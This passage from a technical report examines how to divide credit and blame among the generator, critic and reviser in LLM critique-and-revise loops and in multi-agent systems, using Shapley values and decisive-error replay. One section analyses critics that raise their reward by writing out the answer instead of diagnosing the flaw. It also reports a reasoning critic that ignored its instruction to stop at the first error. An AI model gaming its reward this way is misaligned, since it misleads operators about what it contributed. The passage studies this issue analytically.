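| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Most of these models could fix a problem once it was pointed out, but they rarely found it themselves. In a further test, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the checklist, and the models handled those requirements well but still did poorly on the rest. Both halves applied to the same revision by the same model, so a general increase in effort can't explain the difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding their own mistakes.

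It would be wrong to credit the whole guided gain to criticism, however. The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the grade, so the "critic" was in effect the examiner. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist without telling them which requirements they had failed:

| Model | No feedback | Whole checklist | Told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
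| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

For Gemini, guided feedback adds 63.4 points over no feedback, and the checklist alone accounts for 44.5 of them, or 70%. For Llama, it accounts for 67%. About two thirds of the benefit therefore came from knowing the standard, which was fixed before any draft existed, and about a third from checking the draft against it. The people who wrote the requirements deserve much of the credit, as in the experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues.

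The checklists may also have contained parts of the answers. For most problems, Lee and colleagues created the checklists by giving several models the problem and a reference answer, then editing the results by hand. A checklist that requires an essay to reach a certain conclusion gives the reviser that conclusion.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Developers increasingly train critics by whether their comments lead to better revisions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a draft program and writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict. A reviser, which the training leaves unchanged, rewrites the program. The critic's reward R is 1 if the new program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation of this report, the training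 maximises the average reward when revisions come from

P(y1 | x, y0) = Σ_c C(c | x, y0) · R′(y1 | x, y0, c)

The critic writes critique c with probability C, and the reviser then writes the program y1 with probability R′. On a set of competition problems, 7.88% of the drafts were correct. One round with the trained critic raised this to 11.76%, compared with only 8.36% when the same model without the training criticised its own drafts.

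Most writing has no tests to pass. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead reward a critique by how often its revisions beat the draft, a method they call Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization. They define the utility of a critique as

CU(c | y0, x) = P(y1 is preferred to y0)

To estimate it, the reviser writes five revisions from each critique, which makes the estimate depend much less on luck than a single revision would. A judge compares each revision with the draft twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a tie counts as half a win.

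Utility compares the revision with the draft, so it includes any improvement the reviser would have made without a critique. In Yu and colleagues' tests, direct revisions, which are made without a critique, scored 72.6% on this measure. Revisions made with an untrained LLaMA-2-7B critic scored slightly lower, at 70.8%, and training the critic raised the score to 81.1%. The trained critic therefore added about 8.5 points, and most of the 81.1% is attributable to the reviser.

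The training itself is less vulnerable to this error than the reported score. Like CTRL and TAISCORE, it compares several critiques of the same draft. The loss for each critique contains the term

log Z − CU / β

where Z is the average of exp(CU / β) over the critiques of that draft and β is a constant. If the reviser's own ability raises every utility by the same amount a, then log Z rises by a/β and so does CU/β, and the two cancel. This stops working when the reviser is so strong that it nearly always beats the draft, because the utilities are then all close to 1 and hardly distinguish one critique from another.

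So these rewards capture a causal effect, at least on average. With the draft and the reviser held constant, a critique that reliably earns a higher reward than the others must be changing what the reviser writes. But the rewards measure the effect on only that reviser, and they don't depend on how the critique produced it.

### Critiques that contain the answer

A critic can improve a revision by finding the flaw in the draft or by solving the task itself and passing on the solution. The synthetic tasks in Saunders and colleagues' paper include both kinds of critique. In one task, the model adds 505579 and 900050 and gets 1505629. The critique states that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, so the reviser only has to copy it. In another, the model has to satisfy a list of logical conditions at once, and the critique identifies a condition that the model's answer fails, but the reviser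 still has to find a solution.

CTRL's reward gives these two kinds of help equal credit if they are equally likely to produce a correct revision. A critic could even send the reviser a complete corrected program. The log would list the reviser as the author of the final code, and the critic's high reward would suggest that it is very good at judging others' work. Both would be misleading, because the critic wrote the program itself.

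Training may favour critics that state the answer instead of identifying the flaw. Suppose a critic is rewarded when the revision is correct. If it identifies the flaw 80% of the time and the reviser can repair it in half of those cases, 40% of revisions are correct. If it instead solves the problem correctly half the time and the reviser copies 95% of its solutions, 47.5% are correct. The critic gets more reward by stating answers, even though it is better at finding flaws. These numbers are invented and are not evidence of how often this happens in practice.

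There are several ways to discourage it. Kim and colleagues' prompt tells the critic not to rewrite the response, which rules out the most obvious form but not a critique that dictates a sentence. Meng and colleagues reward the critic separately for a correct diagnosis. Their critic predicts which requirements a web page meets, without seeing any test results, and its diagnosis score is

D = (share of failed requirements it identifies) + (share of met requirements it identifies) − 1

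If a page fails four requirements and meets six, a critic that correctly identifies three of the failures and five of the passes gets a diagnosis score, D, of 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58. A critic that declares everything broken scores zero. Supplying corrected code doesn't raise D. In the paper's tests, rewarding diagnosis first and then also rewarding successful revisions produced better final pages than rewarding either one alone. However, the second stage gives diagnosis a weight of only 0.2, so a critic could still increase its reward by supplying solutions.

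An operator who suspects that critiques contain answers can remove the stated answers, keep the descriptions of the flaws, and run the reviser again. In an invented case with 100 runs per condition:

| What the reviser receives | Correct revisions |
|---|---|
| Draft only | 45 |
| Draft and critique without the stated answer | 60 |
| Draft and full critique | 80 |

The description of the flaw adds 15 correct answers, and the stated answer adds another 20. The operator could also give a model the critique without the task or the draft and ask it for the answer. If the model often answers correctly, the critique contains most of the solution.

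The distinction between critique and rewriting is a matter of degree. Telling the reviser that its answer to a four-option question is wrong leaves three possibilities, and adding a reason may leave one. On a yes-or-no question, a critic that correctly calls the draft wrong has already given the answer, so editing the critique cannot separate finding the flaw from solving the task.

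## Dividing credit when the result needs both roles

A simple way to measure what a role contributes is to remove it and see how much worse the result gets. This method is called leave-one-out. Each number it produces is meaningful, but the numbers rarely add up to the whole result. Take a single problem that a loop solves:

| | Generator alone | Reviser alone | Both | Loss without the generator | Loss without the reviser |
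|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can solve it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the pair can solve it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, neither role gets credit for a solved problem, and in the second, both get full credit for one. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which divides credit among several attempts at one question, calls the first case mutual masking because two contributors that do the same thing hide each other's value.

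The totals don't match in real data either. In one of the programming experiments by Ning and colleagues, the generator solved 300 problems alone, the reviser solved 454 from the question alone, and the two together solved 823. Removing the generator therefore reduces the total by 369, and removing the reviser reduces it by 523. These reductions add up to 892, which is 69 more than the number of problems the two solved together.

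### The Shapley value for two roles

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always adds up. Imagine that the roles join one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it makes on joining. A role's Shapley value is the average of this improvement over every possible order. Two roles have only two orders, so each role's share is the average of its value alone and its value when added second:

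φ_G = ½ · v(G) + ½ · [v(GR) − v(R)]

φ_R = ½ · v(R) + ½ · [v(GR) − v(G)]

Here v(G) is the result with the generator alone, v(R) with the reviser alone, and v(GR) with both. We assume the result with neither is zero.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. One agent loses 1 point of reward by pulling a lever, which lets the other escape through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9, and without cooperation they gain nothing. Leave-one-out credits each agent with 9, for a total of 18. The Shapley value gives each 4.5, so the agent that escapes must transfer 5.5 to the other.

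The interaction term is the part of the result that the roles' separate values don't explain:

I = v(GR) − v(G) − v(R)

The interaction term, I = v(G, R) − v(G) − v(R), is positive when the generator and critic achieve more together than the sum of their separate results, and negative when their abilities overlap. Leave-one-out credits add up to the pair's result plus I. The Shapley value splits I equally between the two roles, so φ_G = v(G) + I/2 and φ_R = v(R) + I/2.

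This is the only division that meets four conditions, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole result.
- **Missingness.** A role that never changes the result gets nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Two roles that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- **Linearity.** If the result is the sum of several parts, a role's share is the sum of its shares of the parts.

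To prove this for two roles, we split the result into v(G), which is present whenever the generator is, v(R), which is present whenever the reviser is, and I, which is present only when both are. The generator gets all of v(G) because the reviser makes no difference to it. Likewise, the reviser gets all of v(R) because the generator makes no difference to it. The roles are interchangeable in I, so each gets half. This equal split comes from the symmetry condition, not from any measurement. By linearity, each role's total credit is the sum of its shares.

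### One loop, two sets of shares

Ning and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but anyone can do so from their counts. The value with neither role is zero because there is no program. The reviser's value without the generator is less clear, since it could be either 454 problems with no draft or 906 with a null draft (an empty function).

| Problems solved | "No generator" means no draft | "No generator" means a null draft |
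|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 300 | 300 |
| Reviser without the generator | 454 | 906 |
| Both | 823 | 823 |
| Interaction | +69 | −383 |
| Generator's share | 334.5 (41%) | 108.5 (13%) |
| Reviser's share | 488.5 (59%) | 714.5 (87%) |

The generator's share is 300/2 + (823 − 454)/2 = 334.5 problems in the first column and 300/2 + (823 − 906)/2 = 108.5 in the second. It falls by two thirds even though the models, problems and drafts are the same. Chance can't explain much of this. When the reviser was run again without drafts, it solved 461 problems instead of 454, which would move only 3.5 problems from the generator's share to the reviser's.

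The first column is appropriate if the reviser would otherwise get only the question, and the second if the operator could instead give the reviser an empty function, which takes almost no effort. A statement like "the generator deserves 41% of the credit" therefore means little without a definition of the generator's absence.

The results for individual problems show what the interaction terms are made of:

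| Who solves the problem | No draft | Null draft |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | 295 | 44 |
| The pair, and also each role alone | 194 | 296 |
| At least one role alone, but not the pair | 30 | 129 |

The interaction is only +69, though the loop solved 823 problems, because the 194 problems in the second row and the 30 in the third offset most of the 295 that only the pair solved. The reviser solved 261 of those 295 when it was given an empty function, so most of the apparent joint effect required something to edit but not a second model. Only the other 34 needed what the generator wrote, and some of those may be due to chance, since each condition ran once.

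### How recent work removes an agent

Several recent methods use Shapley values, or something close to them, to divide credit among language model agents. They differ in what they substitute for a missing agent. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) replay the original run until the missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing one does nothing, is masked, or is replaced by a fixed reference model. They propose this scheme without testing it, and they note that the choice of replacement is critical when the agents are different models. The two columns above differ only in such a choice. The paper uses Shapley values only for successful runs, because the shares of a failed run with a score of zero must add up to zero.

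*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tested its method, SHARP, by training a system in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. To credit a worker, SHARP masks that worker's output in a finished run and checks whether the final answer is still right. This is leave-one-out credit, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. SHARP never removes the planner, and gives it a scaled average of its workers' positive credits. The trained system averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best system without such credit, so the signal seems useful for training.

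It is less reliable as a description of who contributed. About 13% of the workers' calls had positive credit, 4% had negative credit, and roughly 83% had none. The paper suggests that much of this tool use is redundant, which is plausible, but two workers that found the same fact would also each get zero credit. One of its examples of a "harmful" worker involves a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reports that there were no formal parties at the time. Without the worker, the system answers "Democratic-Republican". The worker's negative credit seems to reflect a flawed question rather than bad work.

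Hua and colleagues tested their method in two games and a simulation of software development, with the agents estimating their own contributions. Their formula for use after a task also reduces to leave-one-out. For every possible team, it uses the same value, the full team's result minus the result without the agent, so the average equals that value.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) divides credit without removing any agents. A language model reads the log of one run and traces each point that earned marks back to the agents whose content it depended on. If a point needs evidence from agent B and a conclusion from agent E, each agent gets half the credit. Agent C, which reworded the evidence, gets none if the conclusion didn't need the rewording.

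They tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents. Its shares had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out, and it needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. However, the agents in this test worked on separate subproblems, so there was no credit from interaction to divide. In four more complicated workflows, where nobody knows the true shares, they corrupted each agent's output and measured how much the score dropped. The correlation between these drops and the method's shares averaged 0.87 when the corruption was strong and 0.61 when it was weak.

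The main weakness of this method for a critique-and-revise loop is that one log isn't enough to detect re-solving. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no single correct map of which content supports which, though they report that different models' maps led to similar shares of credit.

### Objections to Shapley credit

**Dividing credit takes too many replays.** Two roles require only three measured conditions, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional contributor. A loop with one draft and four rounds of critique and revision makes nine calls, so dividing credit among them would involve 512 combinations. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders instead. Twenty orders of nine calls would take about 180 runs and introduce some sampling error. Even SHARP's simpler method nearly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, although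 the trained system then used about 9% fewer tokens per question. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's Shapley value, net of its running cost, from the task and the agent's track record before calling the agent. The predictor would be trained on past Shapley values, so this reduces replays but doesn't eliminate them.

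**Some combinations make no sense.** A full calculation for a loop with a separate critic needs a value for a critic with no draft to criticise. The same problem arises when people use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where mixing features from different people creates a husband who has never married. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that in agent teams, replacing a message with an empty one changes what later agents read and biases the credit, and that more replays don't reduce this bias.

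Their solution is to replace the message with another that the same agent could have written, then continue the run from that point. In a team of two agents, rankings based on four continuations per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with more precise reference rankings based on 16. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the best possible. But the method measures only whether this draft was better than the generator's usual drafts. A generator whose drafts are all equally good gets zero credit, however much the reviser depends on them.

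*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that, for predictions, realistic combinations can also lead to shares that violate natural axioms. This weakens the case for using Shapley values.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values requires additional methods such as causal reasoning. In a loop, the inputs to the calculation, v(G), v(R) and v(GR), can be causal because they come from actual runs. The equal split of the interaction comes from a fairness condition, not a causal measurement, and no further experiment could confirm it.

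*Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using what we know about causes to divide the credit. The generator always writes first, so an operator could count only that order. The generator then gets credit for 300 problems and the reviser for 523, whichever definition of absence is used. However, this gives the generator full credit for the 194 problems that the reviser also solved from the question alone.

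A more modest defence of Shapley values is that they can be useful without measuring cause. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculated them for the planning, reasoning and action modules of language model agents, and found that combining modules with high values consistently improved task success. That is a good reason to use Shapley values to choose components, but it doesn't show that one module caused a given share of a particular result.

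### When to leave the interaction undivided

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the result of every possible group only if the agents never interact. In the programming loop, the generator's share of 334.5 and the critic's share of 488.5 add up to the 823 problems the pair solves, but the generator alone solves 300.

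It is therefore usually better to report v(G), v(R) and I separately, along with the definition of absence. This matters most when the interaction is large compared with the shares, when its sign depends on that definition, or when it combines large groups of problems whose contributions have opposite signs. All three conditions hold in the programming loop. An operator deciding whether to drop the generator doesn't need the shares, only the comparison between 823 and either 454 or 906.

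Dividing the interaction makes sense when the roles must share something, such as a training reward or a payment between agents. Even then, the operator should check that the interaction is larger than the noise. On one benchmark, SHARP's accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% when only the planner received credit, to 48.00% when only the workers did, and to 50.76% when both did. The interaction is 3.76 − 0.60 − 1.00 = 2.16 points, more than half of the gain, but only about four questions on the 200-question test.

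For a single passage, dividing the credit rarely helps. Producing the word "friend" in the story summary from *RL4F* probably required both the critique and the reviser, so each would get half the credit under the Shapley value. That split is less informative than the log, which records what each did.

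## Finding which role caused an error

More than one model call usually contributes to a mistake in the final text. If an error survives from the draft, the generator wrote it, the critic missed it or failed to get it fixed, and the reviser kept it. To decide which prompt or model to change, an operator has to sort the errors by how they arose and then choose a rule for assigning them to roles.

### Six kinds of final error

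Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 6. It has 96 − 6 = 90 pens left. A loop that has to work out this number can go wrong in six ways:

| Kind of error | Draft | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited and missed | 102 | "looks right" | 102 |
| Inherited and flagged, but not fixed | 102 | subtract the 6 pens, don't add them | 102 |
| Introduced by following a false critique | 90 | add the 6 pens, don't subtract them | 102 |
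| Introduced by botching a sound critique | 90, without working | show the working | 12 × 8 = 86, so 80 |
| Introduced unasked | 90 | "looks right" | 96 |
| One wrong answer replaced by another | 102 | subtract the 6 pens, don't add them | 84 |

To find which role caused an error, the operator checks whether the draft was already wrong, whether the critique was true, and whether the revision did what the critique asked. The operator can do most of this by comparing the logged texts, but judging the critique takes someone who knows the right answer or can work it out.

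In a replaced answer, the old error is gone but there is a new one with its own cause. Here the reviser followed sound advice but subtracted the 6 pens twice. These cases need their own row because the answer is wrong both before and after revision, so the change doesn't show up in a count of right and wrong answers.

It can be hard to tell whether the critic or the reviser caused a failed repair. In *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), a trained critic comments on a model's equations in set phrases, for example that the operator in a particular equation is incorrect. Such a comment can be true without telling the reviser which operator to use. Paul and colleagues read 100 cases by hand. In some failed repairs, the feedback was correct but the new equation was still wrong. In others, the feedback was incomplete or only partly correct. They note that even correct feedback may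 have been ambiguous, and they don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. One way to settle a doubtful case is to give the same draft and critique to a stronger reviser. If it usually fails too, the critique is probably at fault.

### What net accuracy hides

In an invented test of 1,000 questions, 700 drafts are correct and 760 final answers are correct:

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | Total |
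|---|---|---|---|
| Draft correct | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Draft wrong | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The net gain of 60 answers comes from 110 repaired answers and 50 broken ones. A loop that repaired 60 and broke none would have the same net gain, as would one that repaired 200 and broke 140, though few developers would want to release that last one.

The two rates also predict what happens when the generator changes. Let a be the share of correct drafts, r the share of wrong drafts that the loop repairs, and b the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Then

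change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · b

In the example, r is 110/300, or 36.7%, and b is 50/700, or 7.1%. The change is zero when a = r / (r + b), which is about 84%. If the developer switches to a generator that gets 90% of drafts right and the rates stay the same, the loop repairs about 37 answers and breaks about 64. The loop would therefore lower accuracy, even though it raised accuracy with the old generator. In practice the rates would probably shift, since a better generator's remaining errors tend to be harder to repair.

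Suppose the operator now sorts the 240 final errors:

| Kind of error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Inherited and missed | 120 |
| Inherited and flagged, but not fixed | 30 |
| One wrong answer replaced by another | 40 |
| Introduced by following a false critique | 30 |
| Introduced by botching a sound critique | 5 |
| Introduced unasked | 15 |

Of the 240 wrong answers, 190 were already wrong before revision, but only 150 still contain the generator's original error. The other 90 contain an error that first appeared in the revision.

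If every repair and every replacement followed a flag from the critic, the critic flagged 180 of the 300 wrong drafts (60%), and the reviser repaired 110 of those 180 (61%). If the critic flagged all 300 and the reviser still repaired 61% of them, there would be about 183 repairs. If the reviser instead repaired every draft the critic flags now, there would be 180. Improving either role this much would therefore help about equally, which the net gain of 60 doesn't show.

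### How often critiques do harm

Real critics can also lead a generator to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check mathematical solutions step by step. They sent a draft back to the generator only if the critic judged it incorrect. The table converts their percentages for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, into numbers of answers. The ordinary critic in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, the model they trained to make DeepCritic.

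| Generator | Critic | Correct drafts | Repaired | Broken | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 370 | 4 | 13 | 361 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepCritic | 370 | 23 | 7 | 386 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ordinary | 385 | 8 | 12 | 381 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepCritic | 385 | 35 | 10 | 410 |

The ordinary critic made both generators slightly worse. Training improved the results mainly by increasing repairs, from 4 to 23 for the small generator and from 8 to 35 for the large one. The number of broken answers also fell, but by so little that chance could explain it.

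Approved drafts never went back for revision, so every broken answer followed an objection from the critic. Some of those objections may have been sound, because this critic judges steps, and a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. The generator may therefore have broken some answers by following a false critique and others by mishandling a sound one. The published rates don't separate the two cases.

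Yang and colleagues also tried a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the critic. It led to 36 repairs for the small generator and 37 for the large one, but it often did not stop at the first error as instructed and went on to write the correct answer, so they list its results separately. Critics therefore sometimes solve the task for the reviser even without being rewarded for it.

A critique can also cause errors without containing any argument. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions, then replied with standard feedback that had no scientific content and either opposed the answer, asked for verification or supported it. On biology questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large commercial model, fell from 51.16% to 48.84% after the feedback, and 6.98% of answers went from right to wrong.

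The paper describes this 6.98% both as a share of the initially correct answers and as a share of all questions. The second description fits the other figures better, because the three percentages then share a denominator of 43 (22/43, 21/43 and 3/43). On that reading, for every 43 questions the model abandoned 3 of its 22 right answers (about 14%) and corrected 2 of its 21 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

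Xu and colleagues then trained smaller models with a reward for each kind of change:

| First answer | Answer after feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +1.0 |
| right | right | +0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong | −1.0 |

A reward for the final answer alone would score a repaired answer the same as one that was right from the start, and a broken answer the same as one that was wrong from the start. In the paper's tests, this reward did little to improve how models responded to feedback, and fine-tuning on good answers tended to increase both repairs and breaks. With the full method, average accuracy after feedback on three science benchmarks rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain may come from the separately trained model that decides the final answer after the exchange,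 rather than from better judgement about criticism.

The damage a false critique does also depends on the critiques the reviser was trained on. Paul and colleagues tested this in 2023 with small models that wrote equations for word problems. The model got 39.8% of equations right without a critic, 47.2% with the trained critic, and 66.0% with a perfect critic that had the correct answer. They also replaced some of the perfect critic's comments with random ones. When a quarter of the comments were random, the results were worse than with the trained critic, and when more than half were random, the critic did significant harm.

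The model in that test had been trained only on perfect feedback, so it had learned to rely on the critic. Other copies trained with more than 75% random feedback learned to ignore the critic, and even perfect feedback no longer helped them. A false comment that ruins an answer in one loop may therefore have no effect in another, which is a reason to test the critic and the reviser together.

As with adherence, an operator can check whether a false comment caused an error by comparing how often the error appears with and without the comment.

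### Replay and the "decisive error"

Most recent work on tracing failures in systems of several agents uses a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. If the run then succeeds, step t is a decisive error:

Δ(t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

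Here τ is the original run, τ(t) is the run after the correction, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Several steps may pass this test, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest and hold the agent that acted at that step responsible.

In a critique-and-revise loop, the choice of the earliest step has a large effect:

| Kind of error | Would a correct draft have helped? | Would a correct critique have helped? | Would a correct revision have helped? | Role held responsible |
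|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited and missed | yes | yes, if the reviser could use it | yes | generator |
| Inherited and flagged, but not fixed | yes | no, it was already correct | yes | generator |
| Introduced by following a false critique | no, it was already correct | yes | yes | critic |
| Introduced by botching a sound critique | perhaps | no, it was already correct | yes | usually reviser |
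| Introduced unasked | no, it was already correct | no | yes | reviser |
| One wrong answer replaced by another | usually | sometimes | yes | usually generator |

The "perhaps" is there because, if the draft had not had the flaw the critic noticed, the critic would not have commented and the reviser would have had nothing to get wrong.

Under this rule, the generator is responsible for every inherited error, however obvious the error was and whatever the critic did. In the invented test, the generator would be blamed for nearly all of the 190 failures that started wrong. The critic would be blamed for 30 failures and the reviser for 20. None of the critic's 120 misses would count against it, although a better critique would have rescued many of those answers and so meets the same criterion.

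Choosing the earliest step makes sense in a long run where one early mistake misleads every later agent, but it is a poor way to evaluate a critic, whose job is to catch mistakes that another agent made earlier. An operator can instead list every step that passes the test, or keep the wrong draft fixed and check which later call could have corrected it.

The definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting any mistake would lead to success, because every later action would also be correct. In later papers, the run instead continues from the corrected step. This reading is more useful because it allows for the possibility that the reviser could still break a corrected draft.

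Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, turned this version into a procedure. A model with access to the right answer goes through a failed run from the start, proposes a small correction at each step, and reruns everything after it. The decisive error is the first step whose correction makes the run succeed. They also corrupted steps in successful runs and, if a run then failed, labelled the corrupted step as the cause. They produced more than 2,000 labelled failures using six multi-agent systems.

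These replays are much better evidence than reading a transcript, but when a search covers many steps, a replay may succeed by chance. Suppose a failed run would succeed 10% of the time if rerun from any step without a correction. Even if no correction made any difference, a search through ten steps would then find at least one success 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the time. Because the search stops at the first success, these chance successes also bias the result towards early steps. Rerunning each step several times, with and without the correction, guards against this.

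A correction can also reveal too much. In *AgenTracer*, the model that proposes corrections is supposed to fix only the local mistake without giving away the full solution. If it still includes part of the solution when correcting an early step, that step will pass the test even if its original mistake was harmless.

### When two calls are at fault

The decisive-error test gives a yes or no for each step. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004):

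degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. The best-known example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

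A loop can have two faults that are both necessary for an error, or two that are each sufficient. Suppose the generator gives the wrong date for a battle, the critic misses it, and the reviser fixes only what the critic raises. Both faults are necessary, because the final answer would have been right if the generator had given the correct date or the critic had caught the mistake. Now suppose the question asks for the date and the place, the generator gets only the date wrong, and the reviser changes the correct place to a wrong one. Each fault is sufficient to make the answer wrong.

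| | Two necessary faults | Two sufficient faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty calls | generator and critic | generator and reviser |
| Result if only the generator's fault is undone | right | wrong |
| Result if only the other fault is undone | right | wrong |
| Earliest decisive error | generator | none |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The degrees of responsibility reflect how many calls an operator must repair to prevent the error. Repairing either call is enough when both faults were needed to cause the error, but the operator must repair both calls when either fault was sufficient on its own. Shapley shares would be one half each in both cases, so they wouldn't distinguish the two. But degrees of responsibility don't always add up to 1, so they are unsuitable for dividing a fixed reward.

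The "none" in the table is based on defining a correction as undoing one particular mistake in a step. If a correction instead means replacing the whole revision with a perfect one, the reviser passes the test and is assigned all the responsibility, even for a date it didn't write. The operator has to choose a definition in advance.

The measure also works with several critics. Suppose three critics vote on each draft and the reviser acts only if at least two object. If all three miss an error, changing one vote wouldn't have corrected the answer, so each has a degree of 1/2. If one objects, either of the other two could have corrected the answer by objecting too, so each of them has a degree of 1. A critic's responsibility therefore rises when another critic catches the error, even though its own vote is the same. The degree correctly describes what would have changed the result, but it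 is a poor measure of a critic's skill, which is better judged by how many wrong drafts the critic flags.

Responsibility in this sense also ignores what each call was told to do. Chockler and Halpern separately measure blame, which accounts for what an agent knew. A reviser that never saw the source material could hardly have known that the date was wrong, so it would deserve little blame for leaving it in.

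When no single correction rescues a run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, a system has to find the missing character in an Unlambda program. One agent retrieves an incomplete list of definitions, a second passes it on without checking, and a third invents a solution based on it. Correcting either of the first two steps would help but wouldn't fully fix the answer, so the paper names the invented solution as the decisive error. The earliest-step rule tends to place responsibility on an early step, but here it falls on a late one. A model estimates how much each correction would help, without rerunning the system.

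### How well automatic methods find the fault

Reruns are expensive, so several groups have tried to identify the faulty agent and step from the log alone. The usual test is the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with their definition. Its 184 failures are attempts at real-world questions, from two sources:

- 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and have at most 10 steps.
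- 58 come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents that people designed, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

Three experts assigned the labels by judgement rather than by replay, spending about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled disagreements by discussion.

The original study tested two simple approaches, among others, with GPT-4o. In one, the model reads the whole log at once. In the other, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels as mistaken. The first approach identified the agent at fault more often but the mistaken step less often, and neither approach found the right step often.

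*AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its replayed and corrupted runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that uses GPT-4o without further training. EMFA starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to earlier steps, noting where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and GPT-4o judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

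| Method | Receives the correct answer? | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | no | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | no | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| AgenTracer-8B | no | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA | no | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
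| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | yes | not reported | 22.4% | not reported | 53.2% |

EMFA has the best step-level results in its own comparison with ten other methods. DCFA scores higher on the assembled teams, but it uses the correct answer, which an operator investigating a live failure may not have. The best of these methods find the exact step in about half of the short runs and a third of the longer ones. They are much better than the 2025 methods, but not reliable enough to determine responsibility for a single failure.

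These methods may be more useful for finding which agent causes the most failures across many runs. In the original study, all three methods tested agreed with the human labels on which Magentic-One agent that was, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. An operator with hundreds of failed runs could use such a method to decide which agent to examine first.

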